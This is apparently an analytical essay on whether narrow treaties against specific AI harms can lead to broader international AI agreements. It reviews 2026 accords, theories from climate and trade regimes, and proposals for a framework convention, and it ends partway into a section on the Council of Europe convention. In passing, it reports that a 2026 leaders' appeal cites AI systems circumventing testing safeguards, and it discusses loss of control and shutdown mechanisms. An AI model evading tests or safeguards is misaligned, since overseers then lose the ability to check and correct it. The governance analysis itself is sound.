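# Narrow treaties on specific AI harms as a route to broader international agreement

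## Narrow treaties, broad treaties and the state of AI agreements in 2026

A narrow AI treaty would be a binding agreement between states on one harm, weapon or practice, such as the use of AI to make sexual images of children. A comprehensive treaty would cover AI as a whole, or at least its most serious risks. Governments have not agreed on a comprehensive treaty, so some researchers and diplomats propose starting with a single harm that almost every government already condemns and building from there. A narrow treaty might help states reach a broader agreement, or they might settle for it because it is easier.

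### How states make a treaty

The Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates exports of conventional weapons, is a useful example because it ran into trouble at several stages. The first stage is negotiating a text, which diplomats did at the UN in 2012 and 2013 under a consensus rule that let any participating state block a decision by formally objecting. Iran, North Korea and Syria objected in March 2013, so supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly, which can decide by vote. The Assembly adopted it on April 2 by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions.

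Adopting a treaty settles its wording but does not bind any state. A government that signs the treaty declares that it intends to join, and in the meantime it must not act to defeat the treaty's purpose. A signatory accepts the treaty as binding by ratifying it, which usually requires domestic approval. In the United States, two-thirds of the senators voting must consent. The United States signed the Arms Trade Treaty in September 2013, never ratified it, and told the UN in 2019 that it did not intend to. A treaty enters into force once enough states have ratified it. The Arms Trade Treaty took effect on December 24, 2014, ninety days after the fiftieth ratification, and only for the states that had ratified it. Russia and India, which had abstained in the vote to adopt it, did not join. A vote can therefore prevent a veto from blocking a text, but states that dislike the text can still decline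 to ratify it.

Treaties can also grow through protocols, which are further treaties attached to an existing one and usually add specific duties. States may join or decline an optional protocol separately from the parent treaty. The United States, for example, ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1992 but has never joined its first optional protocol, which lets individuals bring complaints to a UN committee. By contrast, a state that joins the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the forum for the current talks on autonomous weapons, must accept at least two of its protocols. A framework convention sets general aims and institutions and leaves the detailed duties to later protocols.

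Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party is keeping an agreement, while enforcement is what other states do when a party breaks it, such as imposing sanctions. Different bodies often do the two jobs. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency documented Iran's undeclared nuclear activities from 2003 onward, and the UN Security Council imposed sanctions in December 2006. Many treaties have little of either. Under the Arms Trade Treaty, governments report each year on their own arms transfers, and no inspectorate checks the reports.

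### What a narrow treaty could do to a broad one

Arguments about narrow treaties often combine three claims that need separate evidence. The first is that a treaty against AI-made sexual images of children might be worth having if it helps police find offenders and protect children, even if states never sign anything else about AI. The second, the stepping-stone claim, is that the same treaty might make a later, broader agreement more likely or better. The third is that it might make the broader agreement less likely or delay it, which is called displacement or crowding out. This could happen because ministers point to the narrow treaty as proof that they have dealt with AI, or because a foreign ministry with only a few AI specialists cannot staff two negotiations at once.

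A narrow treaty's value in itself is a poor guide to its effect on a broader one. An excellent child-protection treaty could still displace a broader agreement, while a weak one could conceivably help, say by leaving behind a technical committee that later negotiators find useful. A narrow treaty may also have no effect on the prospects for a broad one. This seems the right starting assumption, since the stepping-stone and displacement claims both need some mechanism to carry the effect from one negotiation to the next.

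The stepping-stone claim holds for a narrow treaty if three conditions are met. First, a broader agreement must follow, meaning one that covers more harms or practices than the narrow treaty did. This is not enough on its own, because states sign many treaties and a broad one will sometimes follow a narrow one by coincidence. Second, something in the broader agreement must be traceable to the narrow one, such as a method of inspection, a secretariat, a legal definition, or a group of governments that had learned to believe one another's reports. Third, the broader agreement must have come sooner, or in a better form, than it would have without the narrow treaty. Nobody can observe that comparison directly, but negotiating records, participants' accounts, and cases in which states tried for a broad agreement straight away can make it more or less plausible.

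It is also reasonable to give a narrow treaty partial credit if it leaves behind verification capacity (the staff, methods, legal access, equipment and data needed to check compliance) that a broader agreement could use, even if states have not yet reached one. This is weaker evidence, and its value depends on whether the capacity fits the new task. A narrow treaty that led to a broad one after thirty years would count as a success in the history of arms control, but AI capabilities change month by month, so a broad AI treaty that took that long might come too late to be of much use.

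### The agreements of 2026

Governments and companies produced several texts on AI in 2026. The main ones cover a broad range of subjects but have little legal force, roughly the opposite of a narrow treaty. The most prominent broad treaty, the Council of Europe's framework convention on AI, opened for signature in 2024.

The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance met for the first time in Geneva on July 6 and 7. The General Assembly created it in 2025 as a forum for all member states, along with companies, researchers and civil society, to discuss cooperation. It was not designed to produce a treaty, so the lack of one doesn't show that states tried and failed. Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) write in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* that a new scientific panel released a preliminary report on AI's risks and opportunities, with evidence of human rights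 violations and of growing harm to women and children. They also write that Secretary-General António Guterres announced several initiatives, including an AI Child Safety Pledge and a Global Fund for AI. A secretary-general cannot make such initiatives binding on states.

Hickok and colleagues, of the advocacy group Center for AI and Digital Policy, see a growing convergence around human rights in the UN's work. The American think tank Brookings took a gloomier view of the summer, judging by the title of its *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). Both could be right, because most governments may be converging while the US and China, which matter most for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time), move apart.

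In September, a group of mostly smaller powers asked for more. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched an appeal to keep the most advanced models under human control. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) cites recent cases of AI systems that circumvented testing safeguards. Twenty-two leaders from 20 countries had joined at the launch on September 21, according to the Finnish press release *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). A day later, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) put the count at 21 countries and the European Commission. The leaders want mandatory testing of frontier AI and raise the possibility of an international oversight body, but the appeal itself contains no rules that bind its signatories.

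#### The White House accord

President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29. "Super Intelligence" here means AI in general. The News International's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (2026) reports that an executive order issued the same day told federal agencies to adopt the term. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) names the companies as Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, and describes four layers of oversight, including internal and external audits and scrutiny by company boards.

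No other government is a party to the accord, so it is not an international agreement. Kanchwala (2026) points out in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* that it also creates no legally binding rules. webindia123's headline, *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), describes it about as strongly as the text allows, although the signatories left open the possibility of later legislation. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the terms for the companies as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

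Still, the companies did commit to independent audits of their frontier systems, which Kanchwala lists alongside internal monitoring and board oversight. If the audits take place, the auditors will gain experience of inspecting frontier developers that a later treaty could draw on. But the commitment is voluntary, and no foreign government is a party to it, so none has gained a right to see the results.

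#### The Paris Call

French President Emmanuel Macron hosted the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on November 9. *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) lists six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands) and ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, and leaves the declaration open to more signatories. A day later, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026) added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but listed only nine companies, omitting Japan's Sakana AI without explanation. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, did take part in the discussions.

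The text covers the risks of frontier AI in general, including cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and loss of control over the models. The signatories promise a common framework for evaluating models and publication of the non-sensitive findings in a standard format. Developers commit to mechanisms that can shut a model down, including during training and internal use. Policy makers commit to confidential channels for whistleblowers. The language on incident reporting is weaker, as the signatories see value in "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help."

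The firmest sentence in the declaration concerns "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards," but each country's own authorities establish or recognize those standards, so a country with lax ones could comply without changing anything. Stanciuc notes that the signatories set no shared limits on risk, and reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration lacks teeth. The declaration also has no procedure for ratification or entry into force, and companies signed it alongside heads of government, which they could not do with a treaty between states.

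Even the wording differs slightly between copies. The Dutch copy and Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) list verification among the areas in which the signatories want urgent results. The Canadian copy has the same sentence without that word. The difference may just be left over from an earlier draft, and I would not build an argument on it. A treaty, however, has an official depositary who keeps one authentic text so that parties cannot end up with different versions of what they promised.

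#### Bridgetown and the Manchester Compact

Two weeks after Paris, Barbados hosted a Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown. It closed on November 23 with a Call to Action for governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Participants also backed an international initiative to keep frontier AI under human control, and proposed shared regional pools of AI chips so that every country has a basic level of computing power. All this comes from *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), a report by China's state news agency, Xinhua. The report lists no signatory states and gives no indication of a binding commitment. Guterres used the occasion to ask UN members for a multilateral framework within a year, with independent oversight. He leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to hold them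 to that deadline.

The Manchester Compact is at an earlier stage. It is so far only a British proposal, and no other state has joined. Prime Minister Andy Burnham set it out on November 30 and wants to pursue it through Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. In a letter to him dated November 29, the leaders of the government's AI Security Institute warned that nobody knows how to make sure a model consistently acts as its developers intend (Faisal, 2026, *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*). The compact would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks (EconoTimes, 2026, *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center*). The prime minister's office lists beneficial use as a fourth element. It is unclear whether any of this would be binding, but the G20 normally issues political declarations rather than treaties.

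The G20 also works by consensus, and *'Rise to this moment'* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that President Trump rejects the global AI rules Burnham wants. The other members could still agree on a text without the United States, as they did in November 2025, when they issued a leaders' declaration in Johannesburg despite an American boycott. But such a text would leave out the country where most of the leading developers have their headquarters. On December 4, *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (Enikos, 2026), a Greek account of a Politico story, listed China's ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a tight timetable as further difficulties for Burnham. The Greek headline calls the plan a "coalition of the willing."

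The British government will seek international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law, even though Parliament is pressing for stronger domestic oversight, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). This delays legislation that would bind companies in Britain while the government pursues an international agreement that may not be binding.

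## The case for starting with specific harms

A general treaty on frontier AI would have to settle arguments over trade, military advantage, company secrets and who may inspect whom. The 2026 texts mostly avoid these arguments. People who want to start with one harm think governments can postpone most of them and still make them easier to settle later. It is less obvious how a treaty on abuse images could affect later talks on something quite different.

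A narrow treaty might lead to broader agreement in at least five ways. A single harm may involve fewer disputed interests. The treaty may leave staff and methods that other bodies can reuse, and governments may learn from it which of their partners keep promises. The coalition and norms behind it may carry over to new subjects. Finally, the parties may widen the treaty by amendment or protocol. Any of these could work even if the others fail. Most of the theory comes from studies of climate policy, trade and European integration.

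### Fewer disputed interests

In *The Regime Complex for Climate Change*, Keohane and Victor (2010) asked why two decades of climate talks had produced no comprehensive system of rules. They found a "regime complex", a loosely connected set of narrow agreements and institutions with no overall hierarchy. They expect a comprehensive arrangement only when nearly all the most powerful states have similar interests across a broad subject. When interests diverge, governments may prefer several narrow arrangements to any comprehensive one they could realistically get. At the G20 summit in Pittsburgh in September 2009, for example, leaders made little progress on limiting greenhouse gases in general but agreed to reduce fossil-fuel subsidies.

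This can work with AI only if governments keep the narrow subject separate from their other disputes, and they often can't. Kimmel (2026), a former US diplomat writing in the newsletter ChinaTalk, recalls that after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in 2022, China suspended military, law enforcement and climate talks with the United States, even though none of them was about Taiwan.

Fewer disputes would also explain only how states reach the first treaty, not how they move from it to a broader one. Keohane and Victor do not claim that narrow agreements lead to a broad one, and they warn that pursuing a comprehensive regime may divert attention from more practical efforts. In a summary of *The Regime Complex for Climate Change*, they allow that the UN climate convention could still become comprehensive if the main players' preferences converge. A supporter of the stepping-stone claim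 therefore has to explain how a narrow AI treaty would change states' preferences.

In *Building Blocks for Global Climate Protection*, Stewart, Oppenheimer and Rudyk (2013) propose small arrangements among governments, cities and companies, who would join for reasons other than climate, such as cheaper energy, and cut emissions as a by-product. Some would be clubs whose benefits go mainly to members. Others would work through existing organizations with a different mission. In some markets, a dominant regulator or company could set a standard that the rest have to follow, as California has done with vehicle emissions. They expect early cuts to clarify what binding limits would cost and to lower that cost, which might change the minds of reluctant governments. They also expect cooperation to build trust. They concede that these initiatives could displace the UN talks by drawing energy away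 from them and giving the impression that small initiatives are enough.

A narrow AI treaty could similarly reveal what safety testing costs a developer. Opponents of wider testing could use that cost as an argument only if it turned out to be high.

The order of events in climate policy since 2013 fits the stepping-stone claim, but it does not show that small initiatives brought about the Paris Agreement of 2015. Nearly every state joined that agreement, but each government chooses its own target. Rudyk, Oppenheimer and Stewart had earlier hoped that building blocks would help secure binding limits. After Paris, they presented the blocks as a complement to the agreement, needed because the initial national commitments fell short.

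### Staff and methods that others can reuse

In the late 1990s the World Bank set up the Prototype Carbon Fund to invest early in emission-cutting projects in developing countries. The Kyoto Protocol's Clean Development Mechanism was meant to encourage the same kind of investment. Keohane and Victor write that experience with the fund's projects helped speed the design of the mechanism's rules and probably raised the quality of later projects. The smaller scheme made an identifiable contribution to the larger one, although the two did nearly the same job.

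Stewart, Oppenheimer and Rudyk planned for such transfers in a companion essay, *A new strategy for global climate protection* (2013), which proposes linking the small arrangements to the UN climate system through shared monitoring and reporting of emissions. For AI, a body that tests whether models can help someone make a pathogen might later test for other dangerous abilities with many of the same people and much of the same equipment. A police unit that matches known abuse images could probably reuse less of its staff and equipment for other AI harms.

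Even when two treaty bodies have similar tasks, the later one can build on the earlier one's work only if it has access to it. A narrow treaty may guarantee companies that inspectors will use their data for only one purpose, which could prevent anyone else from using it. Governments also leave existing equipment unused when relations are bad. Kimmel notes that during the 2023 spy balloon incident, the US defense secretary tried to call his Chinese counterpart on the two countries' crisis hotline, but the Chinese military did not connect the call.

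If a narrow body ran for years and the founders of a broader one then hired new people and wrote methods from scratch, that would count against this mechanism.

### Learning who keeps promises

Governments that have watched one another comply with a small agreement may be more willing to risk a larger one, but they learn from compliance only if they would notice a violation. In 2015 the United States and China each promised not to support the theft of commercial secrets by hacking "with the intent of providing competitive advantages" to companies. Kimmel calls the agreement short-lived and unenforceable, because neither side trusted the other to judge intent. Governments can spend years in a treaty like that and learn little about each other.

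For a narrow treaty to lead to a broader one, trust earned on one subject must also carry over to others. A government could be honest about abuse images, where cheating would gain it nothing, and still hide a military AI program. If states with excellent records under a narrow treaty face the same demands for inspection in the next negotiation, that is evidence that their partners have not learned to trust them.

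### Starting with a few committed states

Founders can also choose their initial partners. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998), in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*, point out that many international organizations begin with far fewer members than their designers eventually want. Their strategic explanation is that the states that want the most cooperation can reach a deeper agreement by setting the terms first and admitting others later than by negotiating with everyone at once.

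Suppose five states are considering a treaty that requires every member to accept the same number of inspections a year. States A and B each want nine inspections, C wants six, D four and E two. Each member gains two points for every other member, because the treaty is more useful with more states in it, and loses one point for each inspection above or below the number it wants. A state that stays out gets zero points.

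If all five negotiate at once and decide by simple majority, they settle on six inspections, because no majority wants more or fewer. Suppose instead that A and B start alone at nine and invite the others one at a time.

| State | Preferred inspections | Members already in | Gain | Loss at nine inspections | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 6 | 2 | 4 | 3 | +1 |
| D | 4 | 3 | 6 | 5 | +1 |
| E | 2 | 4 | 8 | 7 | +1 |

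Each state finds it barely worthwhile to join when its turn comes. The order matters because D would have refused before C joined (a gain of four against a loss of five), and E would have refused before D joined. All five end up in a treaty with nine inspections.

Once E is in, though, C, D and E form a majority and could vote the number down to six. A and B can prevent this with a founding rule that any change needs two-thirds of the members, or four votes out of five. If the treaty had instead begun with all five members and raised the number from zero one inspection at a time, the same rule would have let D and E stop the increases at four.

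The example also shows why reluctant states dislike this strategy. E ends up with one point but would have had four in the treaty with six inspections, so it has good reason to demand a seat in the negotiations from the start. If membership were worth less, say one point per fellow member, even C would stay out. That is a problem for AI, because the United States and China could probably do without most of what a club of smaller countries offers.

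Gilligan (2004) doubts that the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the forerunner of the World Trade Organization, grew this way, by letting in committed free traders first. Former colonies of members got in easily, including India, which was highly protectionist. The founders of the International Monetary Fund do not seem to have restricted membership to committed states either, and it opened in 1946 with 39 members. Gilligan also argues that breadth and depth need not conflict if members can accept different levels of obligation. In the example, A would accept nine inspections and E two. An AI treaty could similarly put stricter duties on countries with frontier developers.

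Bearce and Eldredge find in *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff* that as the GATT and the World Trade Organization gained members, each institution did less to increase trade among its members. They used gravity models, which estimate how much two countries would trade based on factors such as the size of their economies and the distance between them. In a conference draft of the paper, they say they picked these institutions partly because both decide by consensus, so each new member adds a possible veto.

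The 1998 model is about adding members to a treaty, while the stepping-stone claim as applied to AI is mostly about adding subjects. A treaty on abuse images with duties light enough for nearly every state to sign would be close to the reverse of what Downs, Rocke and Barsoom recommend. Their argument better supports starting with a small group that accepts demanding rules on one dangerous use of AI and admits others on the same terms.

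### Coalitions and norms that carry over

Ernst Haas, a political scientist at Berkeley, had a more ambitious theory of how cooperation spreads. In his 1958 study of the European Coal and Steel Community, in which six countries had pooled control of two industries, he argued that integrating one sector creates pressure to integrate others, an effect he called spillover. *Neofunctionalism* (Niemann and Schmitter, 2009) uses transport as an example. A common market in coal and steel works badly if each state keeps its own transport policy, because the raw materials have to cross borders. Governments then have to extend their cooperation or accept a scheme that only partly works.

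Haas expected business groups and unions that had gained from the first arrangement to add to the pressure by shifting their lobbying to the new institutions and asking for more. He also expected the institutions' staff to broker deals that enlarged their own role. Leon Lindberg, the theory's other main author, put more weight on the thousands of national officials who met in committees and got used to looking for joint solutions.

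Europe produced some convincing cases of spillover. When governments planned to remove border checks within the common market, they found they also needed common rules on visas and asylum, since anyone one country admitted could travel on to the rest. But spillover was never automatic, contrary to what Haas first believed. President Charles de Gaulle of France paralyzed the Community by boycotting it in 1965 and 1966, and by the mid-1970s Haas had declared his theory obsolete. Integration picked up again in the 1980s, and in 2004 Haas wrote that the revised versions of the theory were "no longer obsolescent."

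Lindberg added in 1963 that spillover needs an inherently expansive task, one that nobody can do properly without also acting in neighboring areas. Niemann and Schmitter add that governments have to find the connection compelling, since a technical link has no effect by itself. Schmitter also lists other outcomes, in which governments may set up a separate body for each new task ("spill-around"), give the existing body more authority over the same subject ("build-up"), or withdraw from what they had agreed ("spill-back"). Spill-around is easy to imagine for AI, with one office for abuse images, another for biological risks, and little contact between them.

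How broad an AI treaty is depends on the duties it contains. Police forces can share evidence about abuse images without any rules on how frontier models are trained. But if developers had a duty to stop their models from producing such images, governments would soon have to decide what to do about models that anyone can download and modify. The same question arises with biological weapons.

Haas also tested his ideas outside Europe, with less encouraging results. His 1964 book *Beyond the Nation-State* found that the International Labor Organization, which brings together governments, employers and unions, had built up a meaningful body of labor law but could not rise above the politics of its member governments. In a new introduction to the book, Ruggie and three co-authors (2008) explain that the three groups lacked common aims and that agreement settled at the "lowest common denominator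 of neutral technical services." The members of a global AI treaty would resemble the labor organization's more than they would six neighboring states in western Europe.

The political scientist Stanley Hoffmann objected that success in "low politics", meaning economic and social coordination, would have little effect on the "high politics" of national sovereignty. Haas denied that the two were so clearly separate. The objection looks strong for AI, because child protection is mostly low politics and frontier AI has moved toward high politics. The stepping-stone claim would gain support if police officials, campaigners or companies from a child-safety coalition joined later talks on frontier AI and changed a government's position there.

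### Treaties that can grow

The parties to a treaty can sometimes widen it without starting again. In 2013 Stewart, Oppenheimer and Rudyk suggested extending the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, to greenhouse gases used as substitutes for the chemicals it already covered. The parties did this in 2016 with the Kigali Amendment. It helped that the substitutes came from much the same industry.

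A treaty's legal procedures are useless if its parties do not want to use them. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has an amendment procedure, but its parties have never amended it and rely on review conferences every five years. A treaty's subject also limits what it can regulate. A convention whose stated purpose is to protect children gives its parties little basis for regulating how much computing power a developer may use. Drafters could write in a wider purpose, but governments that oppose a broad AI treaty would notice, making the narrow one harder to conclude.

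### Who applies the idea to AI

Endorsing the AI Child Safety Pledge does not commit anyone to the view that it will lead to a treaty on frontier AI.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose a broad agreement in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The institute is a nonprofit that considers AI much smarter than humans a threat to human survival. The draft agreement, led by the United States and China, would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Inspectors would check compliance by tracking AI chips and how their owners use them.

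Scher and colleagues admit that governments lack the political will for the full agreement. They therefore propose to begin with confidence-building and transparency measures and work up to it in stages. They argue that arms control has historically developed this way and that governments could act now without accepting the whole plan. Under the draft, a technical body could revise definitions and methods unless an executive council vetoed the change. Amendments would need consensus on the council, which would at first consist of the United States and China. Review conferences would meet every three years.

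The stages all concern the same subject, so Scher and colleagues do not have to show that lessons from one harm apply to another. Delay is still a problem for their plan. They cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take fewer than 10²² in a little over four years. If the early stages lasted that long and nobody tightened the thresholds, a developer could train the same model without permission. This is one reason they want to restrict research as well as computing power.

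Kimmel's proposal for the United States and China is more modest. Kimmel asked 13 experts to score 12 possible topics for government talks from 1 to 5 on how feasible progress was and how much it would matter. Seven of the experts were former US officials who had taken part in official talks with China, and six worked on AI safety or in unofficial dialogues. The topics with the best combined scores included the use of AI for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats, biosecurity controls on models, and risks from non-state actors. Neither government wants a terrorist group to have such weapons, so their interests conflict comparatively little on these topics. Renewed talks on nuclear risk also scored well.

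Kimmel would start a working group with undemanding information sharing and move on to closer technical and political cooperation, which could "build a foundation for more ambitious arrangements." This is a stepping-stone argument, but the first step is a conversation, and Kimmel thinks treaties are unlikely soon. The former officials were less hopeful than the AI safety group on nearly every topic. They gave better than even odds of a productive dialogue to only two topics, nuclear risk and the use of AI to fix security flaws in open-source software. Thirteen people, drawn largely from Kimmel's own contacts, are a small sample, but the more pessimistic group was the one that had negotiated with China for the US government.

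### Easy promises and hard ones

When a state keeps an easy promise, its partners may learn very little from it. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom made the related argument in 1996 that states often comply with treaties because the treaties require little beyond what the states would have done anyway.

A government might learn little about a partner from seeing it keep an easy promise. To use invented numbers, suppose the government thinks the partner is equally likely to be reliable or unreliable. A reliable partner would keep an easy promise 99% of the time and an unreliable one 95% of the time, since keeping it requires almost no sacrifice. Seeing the promise kept raises the chance that the partner is reliable from 50% to about 51%. If the promise were hard, and a reliable partner would keep it 90% of the time and an unreliable one 30%, seeing it kept would raise the chance from 50% to 75%.

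Easy treaties are better at exposing unreliable partners. If the partner broke the easy promise, the chance that it was reliable would fall to about 17%. The objection also applies less to methods and legal machinery, because a good test for dangerous biological knowledge works just as well if the treaty was easy to sign.

The best reply, though, is that a narrow treaty can still be demanding. Governments could, for instance, let foreign experts test unreleased models for their ability to help make biological weapons. A government that allowed this would expose valuable company secrets to a rival, much as it would under a broad treaty, so its partners would learn something from its conduct. But such a treaty would be much harder to conclude. The former officials in Kimmel's poll put the odds of productive talks on biosecurity controls at no better than even, let alone the odds of inspections.

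## The case for a framework convention first

A government that joins a treaty on AI-made abuse images takes on no duty to discuss biological weapons or frontier AI afterward. Anyone who wants those talks has to find a host, settle the rules of procedure and persuade each government to attend. In *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, Villalobos and Maas of the Institute for Law & AI object that single-issue treaties in general regulate one part of a larger problem, as it stands during the negotiations, and set up no process for reaching the next agreement. They would rather begin with a framework convention.

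### Aims, commitments and permanent bodies

A framework convention normally contains at least three kinds of clause, and the 1992 UN Framework Convention on Climate Change has all three. One clause sets the aim of stabilizing greenhouse gases at a level that avoids dangerous interference with the climate. Others impose general commitments, such as reporting national emissions and adopting policies to limit them. These commitments, however vague, bind the parties as soon as the convention takes effect. The remaining clauses create permanent bodies, mainly a conference of the parties, where governments review progress and negotiate protocols, and a secretariat to run it.

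Many narrow treaties also have a conference and a secretariat, but a treaty on abuse images would limit its conference to that subject, whereas the climate conference can take up any part of the climate problem.

Villalobos and Maas cite the legal scholar Timothy Meyer, who argues that a standing conference makes it harder for governments to pick different negotiating partners for each issue, so every member knows it will have a seat in later talks. In the earlier example of five states, E would have wanted this guarantee, but A and B would have been less keen because E would have used its seat to argue for fewer inspections.

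A framework might also prevent two rival AI treaties. Villalobos and Maas imagine the United States and its allies agreeing on model safety, with duties light enough to protect their technological lead. China might then lead countries in the Global South into a separate treaty with stricter limits on risk and a duty to share AI's benefits. A single convention could include loosely worded commitments on both safety and benefit-sharing and leave the harder negotiations to protocols.

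Their other main argument is that it is too early to write detailed rules. Under the Collingridge dilemma, regulators know too little about a new technology's effects to write good rules, and by the time they know enough, the technology may be too entrenched to change. Multilateral treaties are hard to amend, so a detailed AI treaty written in a hurry could keep bad rules in place for decades. A framework lets negotiators wait for better evidence before they write the details, and governments that want stricter rules at home can adopt them in the meantime.

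Villalobos and Maas acknowledge that framework conventions have drawbacks. Some governments will do only the minimum, and others will ratify the vague parent treaty but refuse the protocols. Framework conventions also tend to have weak arrangements for checking compliance, whereas some single-issue treaties on weapons of mass destruction have much stronger ones. And a framework can give the illusion that states have regulated the whole subject, which would draw attention away from better solutions, including narrow treaties.

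### Specific duties where states already agree

To limit these drawbacks, Villalobos and Maas recommend a hybrid treaty with a wide scope and detailed duties where states already agree. The Basel Convention on hazardous waste is a precedent. Its drafters wrote detailed rules on moving waste across borders but deferred the question of who pays for damage until a later protocol.

In the AI version, an existing or new institution would begin verification immediately. If governments would not accept a full verification system, the convention would set up a basic one that the conference could develop without a new protocol. The convention would also list protocols that the parties must negotiate, perhaps by fixed dates, and could reserve market access or some of the benefits of AI for countries that comply.

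The deadlines may help less than they seem to, because a duty to negotiate can get governments to meet but can't make them agree. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has required its parties since 1970 to negotiate in good faith on nuclear disarmament, and the five nuclear powers it recognizes have never agreed to disarm.

States probably also agree on less than Villalobos and Maas suppose. They point to two UN General Assembly resolutions from 2024, which call for AI to be "safe, secure, and trustworthy", and to a growing view among governments and experts that some kinds of AI should be prohibited. They suggest possible bans on highly advanced systems that can plan far ahead, that may be misaligned (pursuing goals their developers did not intend), or that people could easily misuse on a wide scale. But planning and carrying out long tasks is a large part of what AI companies now sell,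 and governments that voted for "trustworthy" AI did not thereby agree to ban systems that can do this. States agree much more about sexual images of children, so the hybrid's own logic of starting from existing agreement favors beginning with a narrow harm.

### Two proposals for advanced AI

Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues proposed a Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges in a 2024 discussion paper for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank. As Villalobos and Maas describe it, the convention would aim to share AI's benefits, reduce severe global risks, and ensure that legitimate bodies can make effective decisions about AI's future. Protocols, including one on threats to public safety and security, would set out more specific duties.

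The proposal defines its limits by risk. Only an international joint laboratory could develop a model whose risk exceeded a "tolerable" level, and nobody could develop one above an "unacceptable" level until adequate safety and control methods existed. These limits would go out of date more slowly than a limit on computing power, but inspectors would need an agreed way to tell which level a model had reached.

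*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews such proposals and adds a new one, a Conditional AI Safety Treaty. Developers who used more than a set amount of computing power to train a model would have to accept audits of the model, their information security and their management. An international network of government AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable. Like the hybrid, the treaty combines measures that governments could apply immediately with a structure they could adapt to new research, but it covers only advanced general-purpose AI.

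The review also shows that even supporters of strict rules would leave much unsettled. The lowest thresholds in the proposals range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold difference. Under one proposal, states would review the figure at least once a year, while the researchers Heim and Koessler suggest reviewing it as often as every couple of months. No government could ratify a new protocol that often, so the parties would have to let a technical body change the number.

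The power to pause raises the harder problem of who has to prove what. Britain's AI Security Institute stated in 2024 that its tests could not certify a system as safe. If a model fails a test of, say, biological weapons knowledge, that gives some reassurance, but a model that passes may still be unable to help a novice make a weapon. The outcome of an audit would therefore often depend on where the burden of proof lies. Some researchers want tests that would convince policymakers a model is dangerous, while others want developers to produce positive evidence that it is safe. If a framework convention left this question to a protocol, the network could do little with its power to pause until the protocol took effect.

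### What the climate convention delivered

The climate convention took effect in March 1994. At the first conference, in Berlin in 1995, the parties decided that their commitments were inadequate and gave themselves until 1997 to negotiate stronger ones. They met the deadline with the Kyoto Protocol, which set binding emission targets for industrialized countries, averaging about 5% below 1990 levels. Up to that point, the process had worked as its designers intended, and fairly quickly.

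Ratification was much slower. In July 1997 the US Senate had voted 95 to 0 against any agreement that set targets for rich countries without also binding developing ones. The United States signed the Kyoto Protocol but never ratified it. The protocol took effect only in February 2005, almost eleven years after the climate convention. The Paris Agreement followed in November 2016. The biodiversity convention's two main protocols took effect ten and 21 years after the convention, although the first ozone protocol took effect only four months after its framework convention.

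The framework is not to blame for all of this delay. A standalone treaty with Kyoto's targets would have faced the same opposition in the Senate. The United States was still a party to the convention after it rejected Kyoto, so it stayed in the talks and helped design the Paris Agreement. One advantage of a permanent conference is that negotiations can continue after a protocol fails.

But the results for the climate were poor. Global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels were more than 60% higher in 2024 than in 1992. Villalobos and Maas cite research that attributes the delay in cutting emissions at least partly to the convention's lack of concrete duties. The conference has also never agreed on a rule for voting on substantive matters, so it decides them by consensus.

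Tying the agreements together also carries a risk. President Trump ordered the United States to leave the framework convention itself in January 2026. Only parties to the convention can belong to the Paris Agreement, so a later president who wanted to return the country to the agreement would have to bring it back into the convention first.

Eleven years would be a very long wait for AI. At the yearly rate that Scher and colleagues cite, the computation needed to reach a given level of capability would fall by a factor of about 177,000 in that time.

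### The Council of Europe's AI convention

A framework convention on AI already exists. The Council of Europe, a human rights organization with 46 member states that is separate from the European Union, began negotiating it in 2022. It finished the text in March 2024 and opened it for signature that September, and two years is quick for the first binding international treaty on a new technology.

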